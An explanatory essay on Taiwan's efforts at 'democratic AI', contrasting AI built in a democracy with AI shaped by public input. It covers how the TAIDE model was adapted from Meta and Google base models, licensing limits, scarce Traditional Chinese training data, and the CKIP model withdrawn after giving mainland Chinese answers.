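# Taiwan as a test of democratic provenance and democratic input in AI

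## Taiwan's position and two meanings of democratic AI

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, across a strait from mainland China. It makes a large share of the world's advanced computer chips. Its government has paid for a Taiwanese language model called TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine), and since the mid-2010s its officials and volunteers have asked the public to help write rules for digital technology. So Taiwan comes up often when people discuss "democratic AI", which can mean either AI that comes from a democracy or AI that the public has helped to shape.

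Democratic provenance and democratic input are easy to confuse because Taiwan has attempted both at the same time and partly through the same officials. It is unclear whether they help each other. A country may need its own model before its citizens can change how a model behaves. But a government worried about China may also decide the important questions on security grounds, leaving the public little to discuss.

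### The island, its parties and its institutions

Taiwan had 23,224,721 residents at the end of August 2026, according to Ministry of the Interior figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population declines for 32nd consecutive month* (2026). Its formal name is still the Republic of China because of a civil war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), the republic's government took over the island from Japan in 1945 and retreated there in 1949, when the Communist Party won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China. The Kuomintang (KMT), then the ruling party, kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Voters first elected the legislature directly in 1992 and the president in 1996. Beijing claims the island and, according to Wu's *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (2026), has not ruled out using force to annex it.

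President Lai Ching-te, in office since May 2024, leads the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). He speaks of a "threat of annexation from China" and puts cooperation with the United States first. The KMT prefers to lower tensions through engagement with Beijing and stays open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. The smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) presents itself as a centrist alternative. Lai's party has no majority in the legislature. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DPP holds 51 of the 113 seats, the KMT and two allied independents hold 54, and the TPP holds 8. The AI Basic Act, the framework law on AI that passed in December 2025, therefore needed votes from outside the DPP. Local elections in November 2026 left the country about as evenly split. The KMT won eleven of 22 cities and counties, the DPP ten and an independent one, according to the Council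 on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026).

Mandarin is the main language of both Taiwan and the mainland, but Taiwan writes it in Traditional characters and the mainland in Simplified ones, which Beijing introduced in the 1950s. "Taiwan" is 臺灣 in Traditional script and 台湾 in Simplified. Software converts between the two imperfectly, because Simplified merged some characters (发 stands for both 發, "to issue", and 髮, "hair") and because the vocabulary also differs ("software" is 軟體 in Taipei and 软件 in Beijing). A language model that learned mostly from mainland text can write correct Traditional characters and still sound like the mainland, and it may have picked up more than word choice from that text.

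Two agencies share responsibility for AI in Taiwan. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which funds research, began TAIDE in April 2023, runs it, and is the lead authority under the AI Basic Act. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda), founded in 2022, ran the public deliberations on AI. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026) describes talks in Washington held by moda's current minister, Lin Yi-jing. The division matters because citizens' input to moda about language models had to reach the NSTC before it could change TAIDE. The two agencies had some contact, and the NSTC's minister, Tsung-Tsong Wu, attended one of moda's workshops in September 2023.

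Audrey Tang, a civic hacker who became Taiwan's first digital minister, is the person most closely tied to public participation in AI. Tang told TIME in 2023 that "the people themselves" should decide how AI behaves, and not just "a few engineers in the top labs". Tang has since left the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) and is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador at large, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *Audrey Tang*. In 2023 moda became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-governmental organisation that Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, formerly of Google DeepMind, launched in August 2022. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) listed OpenAI and Anthropic among CIP's other partners. CIP introduced the term "alignment assembly" for a public deliberation meant to inform how people build or govern AI. Taiwan already had a precedent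 in vTaiwan, a volunteer-run process for discussing digital policy, and in Polis, the software vTaiwan uses to let people vote on each other's short statements.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text in units called tokens, which in Chinese are often a single character or a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters are a very large set of numbers that start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on real text, finds the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to raise *p*. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

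Training on enormous amounts of text produces a base model. The model's knowledge and attitudes come from what the text contained and how often, so it matters who chose the text. Training a capable base model takes far more computing than the later steps, so a small country will usually start from one that somebody else made.

Developers can then adapt the model in two main ways. Continued pretraining repeats the same prediction exercise on new raw text, such as Taiwanese newspapers and government documents, and shifts the model's existing habits without erasing them. Fine-tuning uses examples of the answers or behaviour the developer wants, and turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and keeps to a certain tone. In one variant, Constitutional AI, the model judges and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Members of the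 public can write such a list more easily than they can edit the model's parameters.

### Two definitions

Democratic provenance is the claim that an AI system is democratic because its data, model or hardware comes from a democracy. Democratic input is the claim that an AI system or rule is democratic because the people it affects helped shape it.

OpenAI has used "democratic" in something close to both senses. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in which a broadly representative group would exchange opinions, deliberate and transparently decide what rules AI should follow. It also said that no single "individual, company, or even country" should dictate such rules. Two years later, OpenAI (2025) offered to help other countries build on "democratic AI rails" and called close partnership with the US government the best way to advance democratic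 AI. In a companion document on security, OpenAI wrote about promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI", and its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) contrasted this with China's "autocratic version".

The 2025 announcement goes beyond country of origin and defines democratic AI by principles such as people's freedom to choose how they direct AI and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. These are standards for conduct, and an American system could fail all of them. In the announcement, OpenAI also says it is excited to collaborate on "global democratic input" in future. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*, questioned whether working closely with Washington advances democratic AI when, in his view, democracy in the United States is faltering. The objection applies to all provenance claims, including Taiwan's, because their value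 depends on how well the country's democracy is working.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable standard for democratic input. It reserves the term "democratic AI" for systems whose development, alignment and governance were "substantively influenced or directly controlled" by democratic processes. A process counts as democratic if participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. This test is fairly demanding, since an assembly that meets and reports but changes nothing would fail it, even though officials consulted its members.

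Democratic provenance and democratic input are both distinct from access, which is another common meaning of democratising AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the term: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and democratic governance. Only governance is close to democratic input, and it can conflict with the others, since a public with a real say might vote to restrict access. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean access, and often little more. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the papers it examined on the theme never stated the purpose of democratising AI.

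The other is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and change without depending on foreign control. Saudi Arabia could achieve that with no democratic provenance at all. A Taiwanese model on an American base, conversely, comes from democracies throughout and still leaves Taiwan dependent on a foreign company. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and score it as a weighted sum,

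S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N,

where D, C, M and N run from 0 to 1 and stand for control over data, computing, models and norms. The norms score, for building in local languages and values, is N = 1 − e^(−ax). Here *x* is the money spent and *a* is how well a country's institutions turn money into results. The formula has no term for who chose the values. A ministry could push N close to 1 by paying experts and asking nobody else. Singh and Sengupta are aware of the gap, since they ask elsewhere whose values sovereign systems embed and "with what degree of democratic legitimacy".

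### Layers of provenance and stages of input

The claim that an AI system comes from a democracy can be true of one layer of the system and false of another, so it means little unless it refers to a specific layer.

The bottom layer is the data, where the questions are who wrote the text and who selected it. Above that is the base model. A team that adds Taiwanese text to a foreign base model inherits whatever that model learned from its original developer's data, and Singh and Sengupta warn that rules about storing data locally do not remove this kind of dependency. Fine-tuning is a further layer, and it takes few resources to control. A small team in Taipei can decide what a good answer looks like, but how far those decisions change what the base model already learned needs to be tested. Another layer is the operator, who can see users' questions, replace the model overnight or switch it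 off. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists control over prompts and outputs as a kind of sovereignty separate from control over the model. In practice, a Chinese model with downloadable parameters, running on a server in Taipei, has a Taiwanese operator and a Chinese base.

Taiwan is strongest in hardware, the layer whose provenance is least useful for predicting a model's behaviour. The chip a model runs on does not affect how it answers a question about Taiwan's status. If Taiwanese hardware were enough, many of the world's large AI systems would count as democratic AI from Taiwan, including some that authoritarian governments run. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that Nvidia and other technology companies recast sovereignty as a technical matter in ways that extend the private sector's reach. Sellers could likewise treat "democratic" as a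 property of the equipment.

The public can also take part at several stages, the earliest of which is setting the agenda. OpenAI's 2023 programme suggested questions about how assistants should behave, although grant teams could write their own. Participants who are asked only how an assistant should answer do not get to ask whether the government should fund one. At the next stage, people write or vote on rules for a model. The developer then has to turn those rules into training that changes the model's parameters, usually with some editing that participants do not control. The public can also have input into law, where a statute binds every developer in its scope instead of changing one model.

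At any of these stages input can be weak or strong. Ovadya and colleagues grade it from L0 to L5:

- L0: the company or government decides alone.
- L1: a democratic process informs the decision, and the authority interprets the results as it likes.
- L2: the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under criteria fixed beforehand.
- L3: the decision binds.
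- L4: binding processes start automatically when some condition holds, such as a new model being ready for release.
- L5: the democratic system also decides when and how to hold such processes.

How democratic a process is depends on whether it represents the public as well as on how much power it has. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 because it makes binding rulings on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative but only reach L1.

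### Four cases

| | The public helped to shape it | The public did not |
|---|---|---|
| **From a democracy** | Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | A model whose American or Taiwanese maker writes all its rules in-house |
| **From an authoritarian state** | Hypothetical: a maker that consults its users and retrains on the result | A state-led model built without consultation |

The in-house model, which is the ordinary case and the one Tang complained about, has democratic provenance without democratic input. Its makers live under elected governments, and elections constrain them through law, but no voter chose how the model handles questions about abortion or Taiwan.

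Collective Constitutional AI has both democratic provenance and democratic input, within limits. Anthropic, an American company, asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for a model. Staff removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. Anthropic later used one clause in training a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at the move from L0 to L1, because Anthropic had not committed in advance to any rule for accepting or rejecting the results. The exercise also did not consult people in Taiwan, who use Anthropic's models and are affected by them.

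Suppose a company in an authoritarian state draws a random sample of its users, lets them deliberate about when its assistant should give medical advice, retrains the model accordingly and publishes the changes. Its users would then have had more say on that subject than most users of American models. One objection is that people who fear punishment cannot deliberate freely, and that the censor would keep some subjects off the agenda. That is a good reason to expect such input to be narrow and to distrust it on political questions, but users could still have input on medical advice. Because the case is invented, it shows only that democratic input does not logically require democratic provenance, not how often authoritarian makers consult their users in this way.

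AI from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose approach Singh and Sengupta describe as state-led, may have neither democratic provenance nor democratic input. HUMAIN, the Saudi state-backed company developing Arabic models, would lack both unless it has consulted the public in a way that changed a model.

### What would count as support or strain

Neither democratic provenance nor democratic input implies the other, so finding both in Taiwan would not show that they reinforce each other. They could exist independently in two agencies. Showing reinforcement would require tracing a link between them.

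The clearest link between the two meanings would be a deliberation that changed a layer Taiwan controls, such as TAIDE's data or fine-tuning. The government promised something like this. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*, Tang warned about authoritarian manipulation of AI and about models from a single source, then said that the content of the 2023 workshops would "be used to adjust the language model". A change that a foreign company had refused to make or could not make would be stronger evidence, since Anthropic's experiment shows that public input can influence a model that no government owns. Public input could also help a national model if people who had a say in it became more willing to use it or contribute data to it.

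There would be strain between democratic provenance and democratic input if a government decided on security grounds, behind closed doors, something it would otherwise have put to the public. A ban on Chinese AI is not in itself a sign of strain, because it could follow open debate. Strain could also appear if money and staff moved from deliberation to model-building, or if officials answered "who decided how this model behaves?" by saying where it was made. It could also appear if the public asked for something that a provenance policy rules out and was refused.

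Delay is another possible strain. Ovadya and colleagues address the worry that public processes slow democracies down relative to their rivals. They argue that such processes need not be slow and that they put the values at stake into practice. This is a fair reply in principle, but it doesn't settle the practical question for a country under military threat, where losing a year may be harmful. A delay to TAIDE or the AI Basic Act that could be traced to consultation would be evidence of this strain.

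Taiwanese officials still say that the two fit together. In a ministry statement carried by 報新聞 (*數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講 籲理念相近夥伴共塑「AI 向善」未來*, 2026), deputy digital minister Hou Yi-hsiu (侯宜秀) said Taiwan could achieve sovereign AI in the collaborative spirit of open-source communities, with ministries, companies, civil society and researchers all taking part in its governance. The statement includes no example of a citizen's proposal that changed a model.

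## How TAIDE was built on foreign base models

Every released version of TAIDE, which Taiwanese officials present as the country's own language model, began as an American model. The team takes a base model from Meta or Google, trains it further on mostly Taiwanese text, and fine-tunes it for office work in Traditional Chinese. The government did not hide this. Before TAIDE's release, Audrey Tang said the project was "building off those open-source models" and mentioned Meta's Llama and BLOOM, a multilingual model with French roots.

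### From the first demonstration to the 2024 release

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) launched TAIDE on 27 April 2023. University professors directed the training, one state research centre collected the text, and another, the National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), supplied the computers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs was responsible for evaluating the models' trustworthiness, according to the NSTC's *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023). This gave the ministry, which also ran the public deliberations, a formal connection to the models, but it does not show that the ministry changed them.

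On 14 June 2023 the National Science and Technology Council demonstrated a first TAIDE model with 7 billion parameters (7B). Accounts of its base model differ, but the one to believe is the council's announcement from that day, which describes the base as the "LLaMA original model". TAIDE's own chronology, *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, lists Llama 2 as the base, which can't be right, because Meta only released Llama 2 in July. Whoever compiled the chronology probably put the later base in the earlier entry. Chuang and Chen, writing for DIGITIMES Asia in March 2024, date the Llama 2 model to March 2023, before TAIDE had started.

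The mix-up also matters because of licensing. Meta licensed the original LLaMA for non-commercial research only, yet the Taipei Times (2023) reported that the council was already promising a commercial version by the end of the year. The council could keep that promise with a Llama base only if Meta loosened its terms, which Meta did a month later with Llama 2.

By August the team had switched to Llama 2. yifor01's (2023) notes on a conference talk, *2023 LLM 產學技術交流會*, describe a 13B prototype built on it that had taken 100 days to train on dozens of older Nvidia processors. The commercial 7B model, TAIDE-LX-7B, came out on 15 April 2024, some months late. The team also produced a 13B model for academic research only.

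### What the team did to Llama 2

A language model can only read and write the tokens in its vocabulary, a fixed list that its developer draws up before training. Llama 2's list has 32,000 entries and lacks most Chinese characters. The model has to represent each missing character as the bytes computers use to store it, which usually takes three tokens. The TAIDE team added 24,720 characters and common words to the list, according to Oscar Li in *TAIDE*. Each added character now takes one token, and an added two-character word can drop from six tokens to one.

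A bigger vocabulary represents Chinese text in fewer tokens, so longer documents fit within the first TAIDE's limit of about 4,000 tokens. It also speeds up replies, because a model writes one token at a time. But the new entries don't add any knowledge of Chinese. Each needs a row of 4,096 numbers at the model's input and another at its output. Together these rows add about 200 million parameters, which are useless until training sets them.

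The Taiwanese team continued pretraining the 7B model on 41.44 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, all of it legally obtained according to Li. This is about 2% of the 2 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 2. But Meta put the Chinese share of those tokens at 0.13%, so the team added roughly sixteen times as much Chinese text as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

The team then fine-tuned the model to write articles and letters, summarise, and translate between Chinese and English. For the Llama 3 version, it used 128,000 pairs of prompts and responses, according to TAIDE's description of the model, reproduced in *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF*. The team's own Llama 2 models generated most of these pairs, on topics that ranged from programming to "Taiwanese values". The team also trained the August 2023 prototype on a large amount of Chinese and English text generated by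 ChatGPT, to keep it from forgetting English.

The team wrote a test of 500 questions on the same five tasks. The 7B model averaged 8.26, compared with 4.42 for Meta's unadapted Llama 2 of the same size, 5.15 for the Llama 2 with ten times as many parameters, and 8.68 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On these tasks, training on Taiwanese text and examples clearly raised scores more than a tenfold increase in size did. But the team was testing its own model on exactly the tasks it had trained for, and a high score for letter-writing is weak evidence of what the model has absorbed about history or politics.

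### The versions since

Meta announced Llama 3 on 19 April 2024, Taiwan time, four days after TAIDE's commercial release. The team trained and tested a new version in four days and published it on 29 April, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). The team could work this quickly because the text was ready and the training took 2,336 processor hours, or about a day and a half on the 72 processors the project had at the time.

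| Version | Released | Base model | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE-LX-7B | April 2024 | Meta's Llama 2 | 7B | Commercial use, under a TAIDE licence and Meta's terms |
| TAIDE-LX-13B | April 2024 | Meta's Llama 2 | 13B | Academic research only |
| Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | April 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 | 8B | Commercial use, under a TAIDE licence and Meta's terms |
| Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | February 2025 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 8B | Commercial use, under Meta's terms |
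| Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 | 12B | Google's Gemma terms |
| Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | February 2026 | Google's Gemma 3 | 12B | Google's Gemma terms |

TAIDE soon became slower to adopt Meta's new models. On 24 July 2024, a day after Meta released Llama 3.1, a user named asd223100 asked the team for a version based on it, in *有機會出LLAMA 3.1的版本嗎*. The team released one the following February. According to Radio Taiwan International's *Taiwan's version of ChatGPT "TAIDE" downloaded over 170,000 times* (2025), NCHC's deputy director, Yao Chin-min, said Taiwan could not follow every Meta update and had to judge each time whether retraining was worthwhile.

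The TAIDE team put the most effort into making the February 2026 version sound Taiwanese. They gave Gemma 3 an extra round of training on selected Taiwanese text to improve its knowledge of local history and geography and to remove phrasing that reads like a translation.

TAIDE's slides from around April 2024 describe two planned models that were never released. One was a 70B version built on Llama 2. The other was a larger version built on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, which would have given the project a European base. Neither was on TAIDE's public list of models in June 2026, where the February version was still the newest. An account named TAIDE_EDU has uploaded *gemma4-26B-A4B-it-task1234*, built on Google's newer Gemma 4, but the upload has no description or sign of the council's involvement.

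### Which layers are Taiwanese

The base model is American in every release. The text the team added is largely Taiwanese, including court judgments, the legislature's gazette and thirty years of Central News Agency reports, though for the Llama 3 version it also included English web pages, mathematics and computer code from international collections. For fine-tuning, a Taiwanese team chose the tasks and topics, but models descended from Llama 2 generated the example answers. Nvidia designed the processors. A Taiwanese bank or school can download TAIDE and run it on its own machines, so no foreign operator is needed.

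In Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026), NCHC director Chang Chau-lyan counts data, computing power and models as elements of sovereign AI. On those three elements, TAIDE is strongest in data and weakest in the model.

TAIDE's democratic provenance is also less clear than its two countries of origin suggest, because American developers do not train only on American text. Chang estimates that 90% of the Chinese-language text in mainstream international models comes from China, and blames this for answers that take China's perspective on Taiwan. The problem was small in Llama 2, which was trained on very little Chinese. Newer base models are much better at Chinese, presumably because they are trained on far more of it, and TAIDE's developers did not select that text either. Google trained *Gemma 3 12B Instruct* on 12 trillion tokens, and an addition the size of TAIDE's 2024 text would equal about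 a third of one per cent of that. A better base therefore gives the Taiwanese team more to build on but possibly more of China's perspective to remove, and only tests on political questions can show which effect is larger.

### What the base and its licence settle in advance

The developer of a base model chooses its size, its internal design and how much text it can process at once. TAIDE's limit rose from 8,000 tokens to 131,000 between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 versions because Meta had raised it. The team can change the vocabulary, as it did in 2024, but it can't inspect everything that shaped the model's behavior, since Meta and Google do not publish their full training data. The team also depends on these foreign companies' timetables. When Meta or Google stops improving a line of models, or stops giving it away, the team has to find another supplier.

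Under the Llama 2 licence, a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission from Meta, and nobody may use the model's output to improve a language model outside the Llama 2 family. Meta's acceptable use policy also prohibits military use. This is a serious limit on a "national" model for a country that may have to defend itself against an invasion. A ministry that wanted a version of TAIDE for the armed forces would have to ask Meta for an exception or start from another base model.

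Google's Gemma terms prohibit certain uses and require anyone who distributes an adapted version to pass the restrictions on. The Speech AI Research Center's *SARC-Taigi-LLM-27b (Taiwanese LLM)* (2026), a separate model for the Taiwanese language, comes with the same terms for this reason. Google also reserves the right to restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement, but in practice it would struggle to disable a copy of the model on a server in Taiwan. Its power over TAIDE is mostly the power to go to court, which is much weaker than the control an operator has over an online chatbot.

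TAIDE's move from Meta's models to Google's in 2025 suggests that it does not depend heavily on any one company. The text, the test questions and the team's experience all carried over. However, the team has not shown that it could do without American suppliers altogether.

### Adapting a model or starting from nothing

The project's leaders never claimed that adapting foreign models would take TAIDE to the frontier. Jane Hsu, vice chair of the government-backed Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, described TAIDE as "standing on the shoulders of giants" in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system set to benefit all sectors* (2024). She said its purpose was to give companies and banks a model they could use without handing their data to foreigners. Lee Yuh-jye, the project's convener, pointed out that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors while "we only have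 72", according to the Taipei Times' *Nation's AI dialogue engine highlighted* (May 2024).

Lee's comparison doesn't show that training from scratch was impossible. TAIDE-LX-7B needed 1,532 processor hours for 41.44 billion tokens. At the same rate, training on 2 trillion tokens, as Llama 2 did, would take about 74,000 hours, or six weeks on 72 processors. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes a single run with no failed experiments, but training at that scale was within reach. Training a model like Gemma 3 12B would be much less practical. Scaling up TAIDE's rate gives roughly a million hours, or a year and a half on the same processors, and a better free model would be available by then.

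Text was the harder obstacle, because the team had only about 41 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese that it was satisfied it could use. The government's newer national training corpus had only just passed 1 billion tokens in January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. A Taiwanese model built from scratch would still be trained mostly on foreign text. Its makers would at least know what that text was and could leave out what they didn't want, and no foreign licence would bind their users. These are perhaps the most important advantages for democratic input, since citizens cannot debate the contents of a dataset that no one will show them. But in 2024 such a model would have been worse than one built on a foreign base, and banks and schools would have had little reason to use it.

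TAIDE's cost is uncertain. In June 2023 the Taipei Times gave the budget as NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion, or US$65 million to US$98 million. These figures are suspect because Chinese counts large sums in units of a hundred million, which makes a tenfold translation error easy. The real budget may have been NT$200 million to NT$300 million. Under either budget, computing time for the final runs was a tiny part of the total. If an H100 costs US$3 an hour to rent, the 7B model's run comes to less than US$5,000. The rest would have gone on staff, text, equipment and earlier attempts.

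### Other Taiwanese models

Like TAIDE, Taiwan-LLM started from a foreign base model, but its developers, two researchers at National Taiwan University, were less scrupulous about the text they used. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Taiwan-LLM*, trained Llama 2 on 35.1 billion tokens, nearly half of them from social media, using at most 48 H100s. For fine-tuning, they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to translate prompts and write answers.

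The Taiwan-LLM paper is more useful than anything TAIDE has published for working out which training steps matter, because it reports results with steps removed one at a time. The full 13B model averaged 54.0% over seven Traditional Chinese tests, level with GPT-3.5. Without continued pretraining, the average fell to 46.8%. Adding about 9 billion tokens of general web text lowered it to 46.1%, although accuracy on questions about Taiwanese culture rose. The TAIDE team's care in choosing sources may therefore have helped the model's performance as well as its legal position. According to yifor01, members of the team made a similar point at the August 2023 conference, saying that Taiwan-LLM would answer questions about drugs because it had learned from pornography and loan advertisements.

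Lin and Chen also collected 20,000 ratings from the public and fine-tuned on the answers that people liked. This raised the 7B model's average score only slightly, from 47.4% to 47.6%, although exam-style tests would miss much of what users care about. The public's input was limited in any case, because users could approve an answer but had no say over the rules.

The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek instead built its Breeze-7B on a European model, Mistral 7B. Like the TAIDE team, it enlarged the vocabulary, adding about 30,000 Traditional Chinese tokens. Mistral's permissive licence gave MediaTek much more freedom than Meta's would have, but the company still built the successor, Breeze 2, on Meta's Llama.

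The newest funding is private. The TAIONE Open Source Foundation launched on 30 July 2026 with NT$300 million to spend over three years on open-source AI, engineer training and sovereign AI, according to *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million* (Jing, 2026). Days later, the electronics manufacturer Wistron promised 2.4 million hours of computing in 2026 and three years of support for a project that *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours* (Aaron Lee, 2026) called Taiwan's first open-source language model. Taiwan-LLM was already free to download in 2023, so calling the new model the first is questionable unless the project also plans to publish its data and training code.

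If Wistron means hours on a processor like the H100, it is offering about a thousand times the computing time used for the Llama 3 version of TAIDE, and more than twice the rough estimate for training a model like Gemma 3 12B. That would give Taiwan enough computing power to train a mid-sized model from scratch, but it would still need the training text and people who had done this before.

### Who uses TAIDE, and who objects

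TAIDE's early users were mostly partners of the project. National Chung Hsing University used it to build a search tool for farmers, and Taiwan Business Bank used it to help staff look up the bank's financial products. The farming team found the tool's answers more detailed than those of an earlier version built on ChatGPT, but attributed this to the Ministry of Agriculture reports in the new database, which would presumably have helped ChatGPT as well.

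Download counts don't show clearly how much TAIDE is used. The council reported more than 170,000 downloads by February 2025. In June 2026, the main releases on TAIDE's public page had about 4,200 in total over the previous month, but one developer's automated script can account for many downloads. Interviews are more informative. *The development of the 'Taiwanese ChatGPT'* (Jao 2024), a master's thesis, found that public bodies and companies were trying the model but had not yet adopted it. They liked being able to run it cheaply on their own computers and keep their data in-house, but found it awkward to install without specialist help.

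Jao also found that users of PTT, a popular Taiwanese discussion board, attacked the government's handling of the money before the release and continued to doubt the model's usefulness afterwards. Opinion in Facebook groups was neutral to positive, but these groups were about AI, so enthusiasts were probably over-represented. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) objected that TAIDE was too small to compete with ChatGPT, and gave its size as 70 billion parameters. TAIDE's commercial models had only 7 or 8 billion, so the gap was wider than the article suggested. The council always replied that it had never aimed to compete with ChatGPT. That is fair, but it leaves open whether a tool for letters and summaries was the best use of public money once commercial chatbots could write both in decent Traditional Chinese. The council's budget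 was cut in early 2025, and NCHC said the cuts would affect the project.

The best-documented use of TAIDE is a pilot at Rende Elementary School, which Lee Chang-Shing's team at the National University of Tainan began in September 2024. Pupils practise Taiwanese and English by talking to a chatbot on a tablet. Thian (2026) reports in *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* that the team started with a translation model from Meta, which had trouble with local expressions in the textbooks, and then moved to TAIDE. The first obstacles in class were mostly practical. Logging in took too long, so the team printed scratch cards with codes. Teachers worried about extra work and about looking incompetent in front of a class, and the school ended up paying for part of their extra time.

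TAIDE handles only the translation in this system. The speech recognition is Whisper, an OpenAI model that the team fine-tuned on Taiwanese, and learners elsewhere can try the system on Google's Colab, according to 李, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *生成式人工智慧與量子計算智慧工具於台英語人機互動學習應用*. The school relies on NCHC's servers, and when they go down, the team has to call the centre's technicians to get the lesson running again. The team is now working on versions that run offline on a computer in the school.

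## Where Taiwanese training data comes from and who chooses it

Text is the part of TAIDE that Taiwan controls most fully, but there is not much of it. Traditional Chinese is the standard script only in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, which together have about 31 million people, compared with about 1.4 billion in mainland China. If everyone wrote the same amount, about 2% of new Chinese text would be in Traditional characters.

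The share of Traditional text in training data is harder to pin down, because AI companies rarely publish it. Wu Che-yu, an artist, puts it at under 1% of the Chinese text behind mainstream models, according to 數位時代's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026). Wu has a cause to promote and started Taiwan.md, a site that publishes articles about Taiwan for AI models to learn from. Public collections of web text suggest a much higher share. CC-100, which Facebook researchers released in 2020, has about 17 gigabytes of Traditional Chinese and 47 of Simplified, so roughly a quarter of its Chinese text is Traditional. The open web probably exaggerates the share, since mainlanders do much of their writing in apps that web crawlers can't reach. Some of the Traditional text also comes from Hong Kong, so the Taiwanese share is lower.

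### Copyright and closed archives

A developer has to copy a text before training a model on it. Chen Chi-tung, a lawyer, told the magazine 今周刊, in an article republished by 數位時代, that this copying counts as reproduction under Taiwan's Copyright Act and that the act's examples of fair use do not cover AI training. Rights holders can file criminal complaints, which strengthens their position in negotiations. Taiwan has no exception for text and data mining, unlike the European Union, Japan and Singapore.

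A case in 2025 frightened many developers. A doctoral student at National Taiwan University had taken Traditional Chinese text from an American open-source site and shared it for free. The dataset included 140,000 articles from the Central News Agency, which filed a criminal complaint. The student settled with the agency, apologised and took down the whole dataset. TAIDE, a government project, had legally obtained thirty years of the same agency's reports for training, so it could use text that was legally risky for an independent developer to use.

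Government text is also hard to get, because most of what agencies publish as open data is statistics. Of 50,000 government datasets, only about 1,000 contained full text, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of government that investigates the others, found that TAIDE's developers had used 58 public-sector sources and had approached the agencies one by one. Only two of the 58 were complete on the government's open data platform. The rest were missing, incomplete or present only as links and titles. In *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能* (2025), the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin argues that the government has to sort out its own publications before it can hope to persuade private owners to take part.

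### Converting Simplified text

A developer short of Traditional text can convert Simplified text automatically. Good software changes the characters and some of the vocabulary, but not the content. The mainland sentence 我国的国庆节是10月1日 ("our country's National Day is 1 October") becomes 我國的國慶節是10月1日, which is correct Traditional Chinese but gives the wrong date for Taiwan, where National Day is 10 October. A model trained on many such sentences is more likely to give the mainland date than Taiwan's, in either script.

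Conversion also can't add what mainland writers never mentioned. Lin and Chen, the developers of Taiwan-LLM, asked ChatGPT what "22K" meant, and it explained the purity of gold. In Taiwan, the term refers to a starting salary of about NT$22,000 for graduates, and people use it to complain about low pay. ChatGPT also said that a shop assistant who asks about a 載具 ("carrier") is offering a bag, when the assistant wants to know where to store the electronic receipt. Converting the characters would not have fixed either answer, but Lin and Chen picked these questions to show off their own model, so they are little evidence of how often ChatGPT was wrong.

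### The CKIP model of October 2023

On 6 October 2023, the Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) Lab at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, released CKIP-Llama-2-7b, a small model based on Llama 2. It withdrew the model three days later. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that when a user asked for the date of National Day, the model answered 1 October, which is China's National Day. The Liberty Times reported that it also called Xi Jinping the leader of Taiwan. When another user asked who had created it, the model named a laboratory at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave its birthday as 7 February 2023 and described its nationality as Chinese, according to a Central News Agency report quoted in the Chinese-language edition of the Global Times. The newspaper's English edition ran the story as *Taiwan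 'self-developed' AI language model says 'the island belongs to China'* (2023).

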